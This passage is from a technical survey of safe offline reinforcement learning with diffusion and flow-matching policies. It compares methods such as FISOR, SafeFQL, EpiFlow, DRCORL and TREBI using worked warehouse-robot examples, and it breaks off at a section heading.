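A diffusion model provides the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy action, which equals −z_θ(a_t, s, t)/σ_t. The score points towards more common actions. Following it is enough to generate actions, but the score does not directly give any action's probability.

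The denoising loss can also replace the missing log-probability. With suitable weights on the noise levels, it is an upper bound on −log π(a|s), up to a constant, so reducing the loss tends to make the recorded actions more likely.

### FISOR's weighted denoising

Zheng and colleagues make this substitution in FISOR. They multiply the denoising loss of each record by the weight w(s, a), which favours rewarding actions in feasible states and less hazardous ones in infeasible states:

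minimise the average over the records of w(s, a) ‖z − z_θ(a_t, s, t)‖².

According to their Theorem 2, the resulting model samples from exactly the target policy, π\*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) w(s, a). Actions appear in the records in proportion to π_β(a|s), so weighting their losses by w has the same effect as drawing the actions from π\*. The constant that makes the probabilities of π\* add up to one depends only on the state, so it affects how much each state counts in training but not the best prediction within a state.

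With the earlier advantage weights for the pillar, each right-hand record counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as a left-hand one, and the estimated angle becomes 20 tanh(αa_t/σ² + ½) degrees. The first estimate is 9 degrees to the right, where the weighted Gaussian stays centred. The diffusion policy continues from there to one of the two routes, ending on the right-hand one in 73 per cent of passes.

#### Why FISOR needs no second network

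The usual alternative is to train an ordinary diffusion model on the records and steer it as it generates actions. The score that it must follow at noise level t is

∇ log π\*_t(a_t|s) = ∇ log π_β,t(a_t|s) + ∇ log E[w(s, a) | a_t],

where the expectation averages the weights of the recorded actions that could lie behind a_t. The ordinary model supplies the first term. The second requires another network, called a *time-dependent classifier*, that estimates the average weight at every noise level. FISOR's weighted loss learns the sum of both terms at once. Other researchers had already used such a loss, and Zheng and colleagues' contribution was to prove that it gives the exact weighted policy. The disadvantage is that any change to the weights requires training the whole policy again.

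The theorem applies to a perfectly trained network. With limited data, a weight of zero removes a harmful record from the loss but doesn't train the network on an alternative action, so its output in that state depends on what it learned from similar states. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which concerns online learning, likewise notes that a learned policy only approximates the restriction to feasible actions, so it isn't guaranteed to stay in the feasible region.

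#### Choosing among sixteen candidates

When the policy runs, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. If the hazard critic ranks actions correctly, the policy takes a hazardous action only when all 16 candidates are hazardous. This happens about once in 150 billion decisions if 20 per cent of draws are hazardous, and in about 3 per cent of decisions if 80 per cent are.

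The same selection can magnify the effect of an error in the critic. Suppose 1 per cent of the actions the model draws cut through the marked zone, and the critic wrongly gives those actions the lowest hazard. FISOR draws 16 candidates and picks the one with the lowest hazard, so it would cut through the zone in 15 per cent of decisions.

Choosing among 16 candidates from the diffusion model makes any action at most 16 times as likely as it is under that model, and adds at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence from it. FISOR does not set a comparable limit on the distance between the diffusion model and the behaviour policy. It replaces the KL radius ε in its objective with two fixed temperatures and does not measure the resulting distance during training.

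On a task where a simulated car pushes an object, Zheng and colleagues found that fewer candidates made the policy more aggressive but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit. They used 16 candidates on all 26 tasks.

Weighted denoising also works when the reference policy changes during training. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) applies it to actions sampled from the current policy, which makes that policy the reference for the next update. The method cannot learn from recorded data alone, because it sets its safety penalty from the measured costs of episodes that the policy has just completed.

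### Putting the critics in the loss

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, keep the ordinary denoising loss L_d and add two terms. Their method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, minimises

L_d(θ) − η E[Q_r(s, a)] + λ E[max(0, Q_c(s, a) − κ)],

where κ is the cost limit and the actions come from the policy itself. Q_r is the lower of two reward critics' estimates and Q_c the higher of two cost critics' estimates. The policy can therefore improve on the recorded actions, but training relies on the critics' estimates for actions that may not be in the data.

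The penalty applies to each action separately, but the cost limit applies to the average. If we ignore L_d and assume accurate critics, the robot at the junction always cuts through the zone when λ/η is below about 2.2. Between 2.2 and 20, it always crosses fast, at twice the cost limit. Above 20, it always crosses slowly and earns 1 instead of the 1.5 that the limit allows. No value of λ/η makes the half-slow, half-fast policy the unique best choice.

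#### What the safety theorem needs

The paper's safety theorem says that a policy that minimises the loss exactly satisfies

C(π) ≤ κ + ε_c + (L_d(π₀) + 2ηB_r)/λ + Δ.

Here ε_c is the error of a cost critic that does not seriously underestimate cost, B_r is the largest possible reward value, and Δ accounts for the difference between recorded states and starting states. The reference policy π₀ must meet the cost limit and incur no penalty. The minimising policy cannot have a higher total loss than π₀, so its penalty cannot exceed the reduction in the other two terms relative to π₀, which is at most L_d(π₀) + 2ηB_r.

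If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, B_r is 100. With η = 1, λ must be at least 400 to reduce the reward part of the excess to 0.5, a tenth of the warehouse's discounted limit of 5.

π₀ must incur no penalty in any recorded state, so practically all its actions must have an estimated cost within the limit. Even the cautious reference policy in the single-decision warehouse example fails this requirement, because it sometimes crosses fast or cuts through.

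The bound does not depend on how close the learned policy is to π₀ or to the behaviour policy. Kushwaha and colleagues separately assume that the average of D_KL(π‖π_β) is at most a constant times L_d. This assumption is doubtful because training on recorded actions mainly controls the divergence in the other order, D_KL(π_β‖π). That divergence can be tiny even when D_KL(π‖π_β) is infinite, as was the case for the clone of the warehouse's operators.

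The method met the cost limit on all twelve simulated tasks in the paper. Kushwaha and colleagues report no ablations, so the results do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the diffusion policy or the cautious critics.

### Flow matching and one-step policies

Training the policy with a loss that raises Q_r requires computing how each of the policy's parameters affects the final action through all the denoising steps. *Q-Flow*, a paper on a related kind of policy, says this calculation often makes training unstable.

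The related policies use *flow matching*, which replaces the noise schedule with a straight line from a random vector to a recorded action:

a_t = (1 − t)z + ta.

A network learns to predict the velocity a − z from a_t, the state and t. To act, the policy starts from a random vector at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1.

*Flow Q-Learning* avoids training through these steps by using two networks. A *teacher* learns by flow matching to imitate the records, and a *student* learns to turn a random vector into an action in a single pass. The student's loss rewards actions that the critic rates highly and penalises the squared distance between its action and the teacher's action for the same random vector. Neither term requires computing the probability of an action.

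#### A distance measured in actions

The squared-distance penalty explicitly ties the learned policy to a reference policy, here the teacher. The average penalty is an upper bound on the squared *Wasserstein distance* between the two policies, which is the smallest average squared distance that actions must move to turn one policy into the other.

Changes that are equal by this distance can differ greatly in KL divergence. If 10 per cent of the robots switch from the left-hand route to the right-hand one, each of them moves 40 degrees, for an average squared distance of 160. The average is the same if every robot instead steers 12.6 degrees closer to the pillar. The switch is harmless and has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The second change sends every robot within 8 degrees of straight ahead and has an infinite KL divergence. A method that limits the squared distance therefore needs a good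 safety critic to rule out small but dangerous movements.

### Safe Flow Q-learning

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, adapt the two-network approach to hard constraints. Their method, SafeFQL, has a safety critic Q_c that is negative when it predicts no future violation. For each action the student produces, the loss adds the distance penalty to one other term:

- −Q_r if Q_c is negative, so training seeks reward;
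- Q_c otherwise, so training seeks only safety.

Tayal and colleagues call this switch a *feasibility gate*. They argue that if a loss adds the reward and safety terms, a steep enough reward slope can push an action across the safety boundary. The gate stops reward from outweighing safety once the action has crossed. It leaves no margin before that, so reward can push an action right up to the boundary, where even a small critic error matters. They also acknowledge that the abrupt switch might disturb training.

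The safety critic makes this margin thinner. It trains towards

max{ℓ(s), γV_c(s′)},

where ℓ is negative in safe states and positive in violations. Each step backwards in time shrinks a negative future value towards zero. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = −1 throughout, a state 100 steps before the end of a safe episode has an exact value of −0.37, and a state 500 steps before the end has one of −0.007. In a task without an end, the value is zero, and a strict gate would never let training seek reward. FISOR's target includes an extra (1 − γ)h(s), which keeps the value of a permanently safe state at −1.

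The paper describes the student's target as the result of a single flow step by the teacher. But a single step from pure noise, even with a perfectly trained flow model, produces the average recorded action, which at the pillar is straight ahead. The teacher needs to take several steps to keep the two routes separate.

#### Calibrating the safety threshold

After training, SafeFQL replaces the threshold of zero with a stricter one, δ. Ideally, δ would be the lowest safety value of any state from which the learned policy commits a violation, so every starting state with a lower value would be safe. Tayal and colleagues estimate δ from a finite sample by *conformal prediction*, which guarantees a chosen level of coverage when the sampled states and later ones come from the same distribution.

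This guarantee concerns where the policy may start and does not change its actions. Testing a sampled state also requires checking whether the *learned* policy violates the constraint when it starts there. The behaviour policy's records do not show this, so the test needs a simulator or supervised trials.

#### One action or sixteen

In a simulated river with obstacles, SafeFQL steered a boat from 500 starting points without a violation. It produced one action per decision, whereas FISOR needed 16 candidate actions to reach a comparable safety rate. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of candidates had little effect on safety, but each team tested only one task, and the tasks were different.

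SafeFQL took longer to train than FISOR (128 seconds versus 113), but it chose all the actions in an episode in 0.14 seconds, while FISOR with 16 candidates took 0.33 seconds. Faster action selection matters for a robot that must react many times a second. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the gate.

### Epigraph-guided flow matching

FISOR and SafeFQL both use a reward critic that ignores the safety constraint. In the earlier two-aisle example, that critic sends the robot left to the marked zone instead of right to the safe crossing. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) trains a single critic for reward and safety together.

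The critic receives a target return ρ as well as the state:

V̂(s, ρ) = max over π of min{R − ρ, m}.

Here R is the discounted total reward from s, and m is the smallest discounted safety margin along the trajectory. A negative margin means a violation. V̂ is therefore zero or positive exactly when some policy can earn at least the target ρ without a violation. EpiFlow finds the largest such target, ρ\*(s), by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets. In the two-aisle example, ρ\* is 1, the reward for the safe crossing on the right.

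Training uses the relation

V̂(s, ρ) = min{ℓ(s), γ max over a of V̂(s′, ρ′)}, with ρ′ = (ρ − r)/γ.

For example, if γ = 0.99 and the robot needs a return of 10 and earns 1 now, it needs 9.09 from the next state onward. This relation alone cannot train the critic to account for reward, because a critic that ignores ρ and measures only safety also satisfies it exactly. Tayal and colleagues found that the trained network drifted towards ignoring ρ. They therefore penalise any estimate above min{V_r(s) − ρ, V_s(s)}, where V_r and V_s are the best values for reward alone and safety alone.

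#### The remaining link to the data

EpiFlow's policy objective limits the divergence from the behaviour policy, Div(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, but training never calculates it. Training instead uses the squared distance between student and teacher, multiplied by a fixed weight α. An earlier version, *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*, was closer to FISOR and reweighted the behaviour distribution.

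The paper varies α on a running robot with a speed limit. It also tests FISOR-FM, which combines FISOR's safety critic with EpiFlow's way of training the policy. Costs in the table are multiples of the limit.

| α | EpiFlow reward | EpiFlow cost | FISOR-FM reward | FISOR-FM cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
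| 10 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

Pulling the policy more strongly towards the teacher slightly raised the cost, probably because the teacher imitates all the records, including those in which the robot ran too fast. The costs stayed far below the limit and this is only one task, but one would expect such an increase when the reference policy is not itself safe.

#### What improved the results

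Both the critic and the way of training the policy contributed to EpiFlow's results. With the policy training held fixed, using EpiFlow's critic instead of FISOR's gave more reward on seven of nine tasks and a lower cost on seven. FISOR-FM, which changes how FISOR trains its policy, got more reward than the original FISOR on eight of the nine tasks, without a higher cost on any.

Tayal and colleagues also tested EpiFlow's critic with other kinds of policy on the boat task. A diffusion policy had no violations but earned less reward than the flow policy. Weighted behaviour cloning averaged 18.6 violations per episode and earned the least reward. These results support using a more flexible policy, although the three versions also differed in how they used the critic.

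The critic's asymmetric loss also affected safety. When it treated high and low values equally, 88.9 per cent of the boat's episodes were safe. With the paper's setting of 0.9, which favours the best recorded outcomes, all of them were safe, but the reward was slightly lower.

EpiFlow still incurred small costs on a few other tasks. Tayal and colleagues attribute them to sparse data near the safety boundary, which can make the critic set ρ\* too high. EpiFlow also assumes that an action always has the same outcome in a given state. If outcomes are partly random, a safe critic must consider the worst possible next state, but each record shows only the next state that occurred.

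## Holding a policy near a diffusion model of the data

FISOR's controller is itself a diffusion model, so every decision takes several denoising steps. A designer can instead train a diffusion model to imitate the recorded robots and use it only as the reference. A separate, faster policy is then trained for high reward and low cost while staying close to that reference. SafeFQL does this with a flow model and measures closeness by the squared distance between actions. DRCORL, by Guo and colleagues, uses a diffusion model and measures closeness by KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the probabilities of actions, and a diffusion model gives no simple formula for them.

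### How DRCORL trains a policy

1. DRCORL trains an ordinary diffusion model μ on all the recorded actions.
2. It trains a Gaussian policy π to imitate μ. It also trains a reward critic by implicit Q-learning, and a cost critic whose loss pushes up the estimated cost of the policy's own actions.
3. It then repeatedly updates the critics, estimates the policy's total cost, and adjusts the policy to raise reward, lower cost or do both.

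Only the Gaussian policy runs on the robot. Implicit Q-learning, as in FISOR, estimates the value of the best policy without a cost limit, so DRCORL keeps training its critics in the third step so that they can adapt to the constrained policy. The critics must then evaluate actions that may be missing from the data.

#### The gradient of the KL divergence

DRCORL penalises D_KL(π‖μ), which researchers call the *reverse* KL divergence. It splits into two parts:

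D_KL(π‖μ) = −H(π) − E[log μ(a|s)], with a drawn from π.

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its actions are, and for a Gaussian it has a simple formula. The second part contains the unknown log-probability. Training, however, needs only the rate at which this part changes with the policy. An action from the Gaussian can be written as a = m + σz, where m is the mean, σ the standard deviation and z a random draw. Moving m changes the second part at the rate

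−E[∇_a log μ(m + σz|s)].

The gradient inside the average is the score, which the diffusion model supplies in a single pass through the network. Reducing the divergence therefore means moving the mean in the direction of the score, towards more common actions. In its simplified form, DRCORL keeps σ constant, so the entropy does not change and the score gives the whole gradient. (The preprint prints this simplified gradient with the opposite sign, which would push the policy away from the data.)

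DRCORL uses the diffusion model's score at a noise level close to zero, where it best matches the score of the clean actions. At that level, the model has trained only on actions very close to recorded ones, so its score may be badly wrong for unfamiliar actions, where the policy most needs a reliable pull back to the data.

#### Why the policy settles on one route

Suppose the recorded steering angles at the pillar form two equal clusters, centred 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The table compares two Gaussian policies.

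| Policy | Reverse KL, D_KL(π‖μ) | Forward KL, D_KL(μ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the right-hand cluster | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Covers both clusters, centred on the pillar | 2.1 | 0.72 |

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own actions. A policy that always goes right and ignores the left-hand route therefore incurs a penalty of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because half the recorded actions go right. A policy that covers both routes often steers towards the pillar, where μ is tiny and the penalty is large. Forward KL averages over the recorded actions, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to half of them.

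The score also acts locally. At 5 degrees to either side of straight ahead, it points farther toward that side, with a slope of 0.6 nats per degree. Unless a critic overrides the score, the starting point can determine which route the policy takes.

A policy that settles on one route avoids the pillar, but the KL term does not favour the safer of two routes. The term equals −ln p nats when the policy matches a well-separated cluster that holds a share p of the records. If 20 per cent of the robots took a dangerous route, the term is 1.6 nats for copying them and 0.2 nats for copying the other 80 per cent. A modest difference in estimated reward can outweigh that gap, so DRCORL needs a separate step for cost.

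### Switching between reward and cost

Like the method of Wu and colleagues, DRCORL estimates cost cautiously, using the mean of four critics plus two standard deviations. It averages this estimate over recorded states and multiplies by (1 − γ)L to get the cost of an episode of L steps. The conversion assumes that the new policy visits states similar to those in the data. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the multiplier is 10, so an error of 0.2 in the critics' estimate shifts the estimated episode cost by 2, compared with a limit of 10 in the preprint's main tests.

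Two *slack bounds*, h⁻ and h⁺, determine the update:

| Estimated cost | Update |
|---|---|
| Up to l − h⁻ | Raise reward |
| Between l − h⁻ and l + h⁺ | Combine the reward and cost gradients |
| Above l + h⁺ | Lower cost |

Both bounds start at 20 per cent of the limit, so for the warehouse limit of 0.05, DRCORL would at first combine the gradients when the estimated cost was between 0.04 and 0.06. The bounds shrink to zero during training, so by the end the method only switches between reward and cost. Guo and colleagues also offer a simpler version that uses a single switching threshold throughout, following the earlier online method CRPO.

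#### When the gradients conflict

Let g_r be the direction that most improves the reward objective and g_c the direction that most improves the cost objective. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, DRCORL averages them. Otherwise it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c/‖g_c‖²) g_c,

g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_r·g_c/‖g_r‖²) g_r.

It then averages g_r⁺ and g_c⁺. Suppose the robot's policy has two adjustable numbers, its speed and its distance from the marked zone. More speed earns more reward, so g_r = (4, 0). Driving slower and further from the zone reduces cost, so g_c = (−2, 2). The angle between these gradients is 135 degrees, and g_r·g_c = −8.

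- The projected reward gradient is (4, 0) + (−2, 2) = (2, 2).
- The projected cost gradient is (−2, 2) + ½(4, 0) = (0, 2).
- Their average is (1, 2).

The robot speeds up a little and moves further from the zone. A small step in this direction improves both objectives, since (1, 2)·(4, 0) = 4 and (1, 2)·(−2, 2) = 2. The plain average of the original gradients, (1, 1), would improve reward by the same amount but leave cost unchanged.

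The projected update shrinks as the angle approaches 180 degrees and vanishes when the gradients point in opposite directions. No small change can then improve one objective without harming the other. Stopping there is sensible if the cost is at the limit, but training can also stall with the cost up to h⁺ above the limit until the slack bounds shrink. Guo and colleagues cite a proof that such updates never make the result worse if the objectives are convex, but with neural network policies they generally are not.

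#### An unsafe reference can hide the conflict

The reward and cost objectives contain the same KL penalty, so both gradients include a pull towards the diffusion model. If the robots in the data drove too fast, this shared pull can make conflicting gradients look compatible.

Suppose the critics alone contribute (4, 0) and (−2, 2), and the diffusion model adds (3, 0) to each, a pull towards higher speed. The gradients become (7, 0) and (1, 2), which are only 63 degrees apart, so DRCORL averages them without projection and gets (4, 1). This update raises the estimated cost, since (4, 1)·(−2, 2) = −6. With a stronger pull of (5, 0), the cost gradient becomes (3, 2), so even the update meant only to lower cost would raise it.

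The strength of the pull depends on a temperature β, since each nat of divergence costs 1/β units of estimated reward or cost. For a single decision with an accurate critic, the policy that best satisfies the cost objective is

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) exp(−βQ_c(s, a)).

On the mixed cautious and hurried warehouse records, this policy has a mean cost of 0.078 when β = 1, still above the limit of 0.05. It meets the limit only when β is about 2 or more. With a smaller β, DRCORL would keep optimizing for lower cost without ever reaching the limit. In long tasks, total cost can differ much more between actions, so a smaller β may be enough.

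Guo and colleagues tested three schedules for β: a constant 0.02, 0.01√t and 0.04 + 0.01t, where t counts rounds of training. The square-root schedule gave the highest reward and trained stably. It reduces the penalty per nat from 100 in round 1 to 20 in round 25, so the policy starts close to the data and relies more on the critics later. If the data are unsafe, the weaker penalty lets the policy become safer, provided the cost critics are right.

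### What DRCORL's theory covers

The bound on cost near a safe reference, discussed earlier, is one of the preprint's two theoretical results. The other is a convergence theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. After T updates, with high probability, the policy's shortfall in reward and its excess over the cost limit are each at most

O(ε_off) + O(√(|S||A|/((1 − γ)³T))),

where ε_off is the error of the critics trained on the offline data.

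The second term is large for realistic amounts of training. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 80 million updates for the five-by-five grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. DRCORL's experiments used 2,050 updates. On the grid, that many would leave the term at about 20, which is the largest possible discounted total if no step's reward or cost exceeds 1.

The proof also omits the KL term, because the update it analyses would have no exact formula with that term. Guo and colleagues argue that the term matters little once the policy has learned to imitate the data. Omitting it may be reasonable in a study of how to balance reward and cost, but it means the theorem does not show whether a diffusion reference helps. Staying near the data is supposed to keep the critics accurate, whereas the theorem assumes that the data are varied enough to make them accurate.

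The guarantee applies to a weighted mixture of the policies from all the updates, but the algorithm returns the last policy. Policies from reward updates get full weight in the mixture, and those from cost-only updates get none. The paper defines the mixture by averaging action probabilities in each state, but the proof takes the mixture's cost to be the average of the policies' costs. This is correct if the robot picks one policy at the start of an episode and keeps to it, but may not hold if it picks again at every step. For example, a policy that always passes the pillar on the left and one that always passes on the right are both safe, but a robot that keeps switching between them may hit the pillar.

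Guo and colleagues defend the assumption of perfect cloning by citing a result that the Wasserstein distance between the diffusion model and the behaviour policy shrinks to zero as the denoising steps become finer. However, a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence or an accurate score.

### Adding up divergence over denoising steps

DRCORL can calculate its KL gradient easily because its policy is Gaussian. If the trained policy is also a diffusion model, its entropy is unknown too. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing the whole denoising process rather than the final actions. (This is a different team from the Gao and colleagues who measured underestimated cost.)

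In their method, BDPO, the policy and the reference both start from the same random noise. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian, and the two models use the same standard deviation σ_n at step n. The KL divergence of one step is therefore

‖m_n^π(a_n) − m_n^ref(a_n)‖²/(2σ_n²),

where m_n is the mean that each model predicts from the noisy action a_n. Adding these terms along the policy's denoising path gives the divergence between the two processes. If the means differ by 0.05, the step costs 0.125 nats when σ_n = 0.1 but 3.1 nats when σ_n = 0.02. A difference near the end of denoising therefore counts far more than an equal difference near the start.

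The sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the final actions, so limiting the sum also limits that divergence. The sum can be larger because two processes may reach the same actions by different paths. BDPO's Theorem 4.2 states that the best policy is still the same under either penalty. The sum equals the divergence between the final actions plus the divergence between the paths that lead to each action. A policy gains no reward from taking unusual paths, so the best policy reduces the second part to zero.

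BDPO also improves the policy one denoising step at a time instead of training through the entire denoising process at once. It does this with a second kind of critic, which estimates the value of a partly denoised action, including the penalties still to come.

On D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks scored by reward alone, diffusion policies generally reached higher final rewards than Gaussian or deterministic policies trained in the same framework, but they learned more slowly. Weakening the pull towards the reference usually raised the reward, but weakening it too much lowered the reward on one walking task.

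BDPO has no cost constraint. Replacing its reward value with Q_r − νQ_c would give a target policy of the same form as FAWAC's. Safety would then depend on ν and the cost critic, as in FAWAC.

### A trust region from the denoising loss

Chen, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Diffusion Policies Creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the diffusion model to test how closely an action resembles the data. Their method, DTQL, adds noise to an action a that the new policy has chosen and asks the diffusion model to restore it. The penalty is the average of

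w(t)‖â(a_t, s, t) − a‖²,

where â is the restored action and w(t) sets the importance of each noise level. A familiar action comes back almost unchanged, whereas the model moves an unfamiliar one towards the data.

If the recorded angles at the pillar are exactly 20 degrees left and right, and the noise level is σ = 0.3 (where one unit is 20 degrees), a perfect model gives a mean squared change of about 1 for an action of 20 degrees, 120 for 10 degrees and 300 for straight ahead. The policy therefore receives a large penalty for steering at the pillar and almost none for taking a recorded route.

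Chen and colleagues prove that reducing this penalty raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the chosen actions under the diffusion model. Like reverse KL, the penalty pushes the policy toward one cluster, but it lacks reverse KL's reward for staying spread out. When the policy is Gaussian, DTQL therefore adds a term for imitating recorded actions, which keeps the policy from becoming too narrow.

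The penalty is also much less sensitive than the reverse KL divergence to how often an action appears in the data. If 1 per cent of robots had gone left, always going left would still have a penalty of only about 8 at this noise level. Its reverse KL divergence would be 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for always going right. The penalty separates rare actions from common ones more clearly at higher noise levels. At low noise it resembles a support constraint, so it gives little protection against a harmful action that appears a few times in the data.

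DTQL minimises this penalty, multiplied by a constant, minus the estimated reward. The penalty is not a hard constraint, so a large enough reward estimate can move the policy outside the region. DTQL has no cost critic either, and Chen and colleagues use "safe" to mean close to the data.

In a comparison that Gao and colleagues assembled from published scores, DTQL totalled 798 on nine D4RL movement datasets and 455 on six maze datasets, while BDPO totalled 852 and 502. The methods also use different critics, so the kind of policy may account for only part of the gap.

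### A cost limit without recorded data

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, combine a divergence between whole generation processes with a cost limit. Their method, RAFALE, limits the expected total cost of an episode. It uses a flow policy and subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each action:

(ρ/2) max(0, Q_c(s, a) − τ)², with τ = h − λ/ρ.

Here h is the cost budget in the critic's units, λ is a multiplier adjusted during training, and ρ sets how steeply the penalty grows. Actions with an estimated cost below τ incur no penalty. At the junction, with h = 0.05, λ = 0.3 and ρ = 10, τ is 0.02. The penalty is then only 0.03 for crossing fast but 4.8 for cutting through, which is more than that action's reward of 4.

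RAFALE's reference, however, is Brownian motion, which only adds random noise and contains no recorded behaviour. Staying close to it keeps the policy varied enough to explore. Li and colleagues tested RAFALE online on seven tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium simulator, and its mean final cost was within the budget on all of them. Those results do not carry over to offline learning, because RAFALE corrected its critics with new experience. A diffusion model of the data could replace Brownian motion, as in BDPO, but the cost critic would then have to work without such corrections.

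### How long each policy takes to act

A Gaussian or other one-step policy needs one pass through its network to choose an action. According to Guo and colleagues, a diffusion policy needs at least ten denoising steps even with improved sampling. Choosing among several candidate actions adds computation. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, IDQL, that takes five steps for each of 32 to 128 candidates, or 160 to 640 network evaluations per decision. A graphics processor can evaluate the candidates in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of evaluations.

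Guo and colleagues timed 1,000 actions on a simulated running robot. Two older methods with simple networks, BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ, were fastest, and DRCORL was faster than the diffusion and transformer methods. The slides for *Don't Trade Off Safety* plot these times on an axis that extends to 14 seconds per 1,000 actions (14 milliseconds per action), but do not give individual times.

SafeFQL's one-step policy was a little over twice as fast as FISOR with 16 candidates. The speedup can be much larger for diffusion planners, which generate a sequence of future steps before each decision. *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* reports that a single-step version was up to 142 times faster than comparable diffusion methods.

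## Diffusion planners that meet a cost limit set at run time

Most of the methods so far train a policy for one cost limit, so changing the limit requires retraining. A diffusion *planner* can take the limit as an input each time it runs. It denoises a whole sequence of future states and actions instead of a single action, executes the first action, and plans again from the state it reaches.

For a diffusion planner, the reference is a distribution over trajectories, p_β(τ), which gives the probability that the behaviour policy produces the trajectory τ. A model trained on the recorded trajectories approximates this distribution, and the planner shifts it towards high reward and low cost. The limit applies to the plan's total cost, so a plan can include a fast crossing at one junction if the rest of the plan has a low enough cost.

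### Plans that cannot be carried out

A planner predicts future states and chooses actions, but nothing forces those states to obey physics. Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, call a plan *admissible* if, at every step, some available action leads from the current state to the next. The states a robot can reach in one step are usually a tiny part of all states, so diffusion models often predict states outside that set. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) shows a four-legged robot's plan passing through a maze wall.

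Planners usually handle this by replanning every few steps. But Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* that choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate plans can favour impossible plans, because the score measures only how desirable a plan is. The same could happen with a cost limit. A plan in which the warehouse robot jumps over the marked zone has no cost and finishes quickly, but its first action may take the real robot into the zone.

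Lu and colleagues train a second model to predict what each action leads to. They discard the candidate plans whose first few steps differ most from its predictions and penalise the rest in proportion to the mismatch. Their tests measured only reward, so the effect on cost is unknown.

### TREBI

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, look for a trajectory distribution q that solves

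maximise E_q[R(τ)] subject to C(τ) ≤ b for every τ that q can produce, and D_KL(q‖p_β) ≤ ε,

where b is the cost limit. This is stricter than a limit on expected cost, though each trajectory may still incur some cost.

To satisfy the cost constraint, q must drop every trajectory that costs more than b. The closest distribution to p_β that does so keeps the remaining trajectories in their original proportions. If they make up a share p of the original distribution, its KL divergence from p_β is −ln p. A solution therefore exists only if p is at least e^(−ε). The best one is

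q\*(τ) ∝ p_β(τ) exp(αR(τ)) if C(τ) ≤ b, and zero otherwise.

Suppose half of the recorded deliveries took a long route with a reward of 4 and no cost, 30 per cent took a medium route with a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, and 20 per cent took a short cut with a reward of 9 and a cost of 5. The table shows q\* for α = 0.5.

| Cost limit | Long route | Medium route | Short cut | Mean reward | KL from the data |
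|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 0% | 5.2 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 13% | 22% | 65% | 7.7 | 0.52 |

All three rows use the same model of the data. In theory, α depends on b and ε, but Lin and colleagues fix α at 0.1, so their planner does not enforce a chosen ε.

#### How the limit enters sampling

Their method, TREBI, builds on an earlier planner called Diffuser. It starts with a remaining budget z = b and repeats four steps:

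1. Fill a plan with random noise and set its first state to the current one.
2. At each denoising step, predict the plan's total reward and cost. If the predicted cost is within z, move the plan in the direction α∇R, towards more reward. Otherwise, use α(∇R − n∇C), which also pushes the cost down.
3. Generate several plans this way and choose the one with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within z.
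4. Execute the first action, observe its cost c, and change the budget to (z − c)/γ.

EpiFlow updates its target return with the same formula. If the robot exceeds the cost limit, z becomes negative and TREBI tries to reduce cost for the rest of the episode.

The constant n replaces the zero probability in q\*, which has no usable gradient. Lin and colleagues set n to 100 or 1,000. On a task with a swinging pendulum, raising it to 10,000 reduced the reward and worsened violations because such a steep penalty disrupts the denoising.

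#### What the error bound covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, a trajectory drawn from q\* satisfies

C(τ) ≤ b + Σ γ^t K/√N(s_t, a_t),

where N counts the records of each state and action and K is a constant. The theory assumes that the error in each estimated cost shrinks with √N and that the planner reproduces these estimates exactly.

The bound is useful only with a lot of data. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and 100 records of every pair in a long trajectory, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 10, twice the warehouse's discounted limit of 5. Reducing that excess to 0.5 takes 40,000 records of each pair.

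A more basic problem arises when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a worker blocked an aisle in half of the recorded deliveries, at a cost of 5, and the aisle was clear in the other half. With b = 0, q\* keeps only the deliveries with a clear aisle. The robot follows a plan with no worker in it but still meets one half of the time, because it can repeat the recorded actions but can't control whether a worker is there.

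Lin and colleagues acknowledge that planning over trajectories is exact only when outcomes are predictable. Their reward bound includes an error term to account for this, proportional to √(Lε/2) for episodes of L steps, but their cost bound does not. Even the reward bound is uninformative unless ε is below 2/L, which is 0.002 for 1,000 steps. A solution would then exist only if at least 99.8 per cent of the behaviour policy's trajectories were already within the limit.

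#### TREBI in an advertising system

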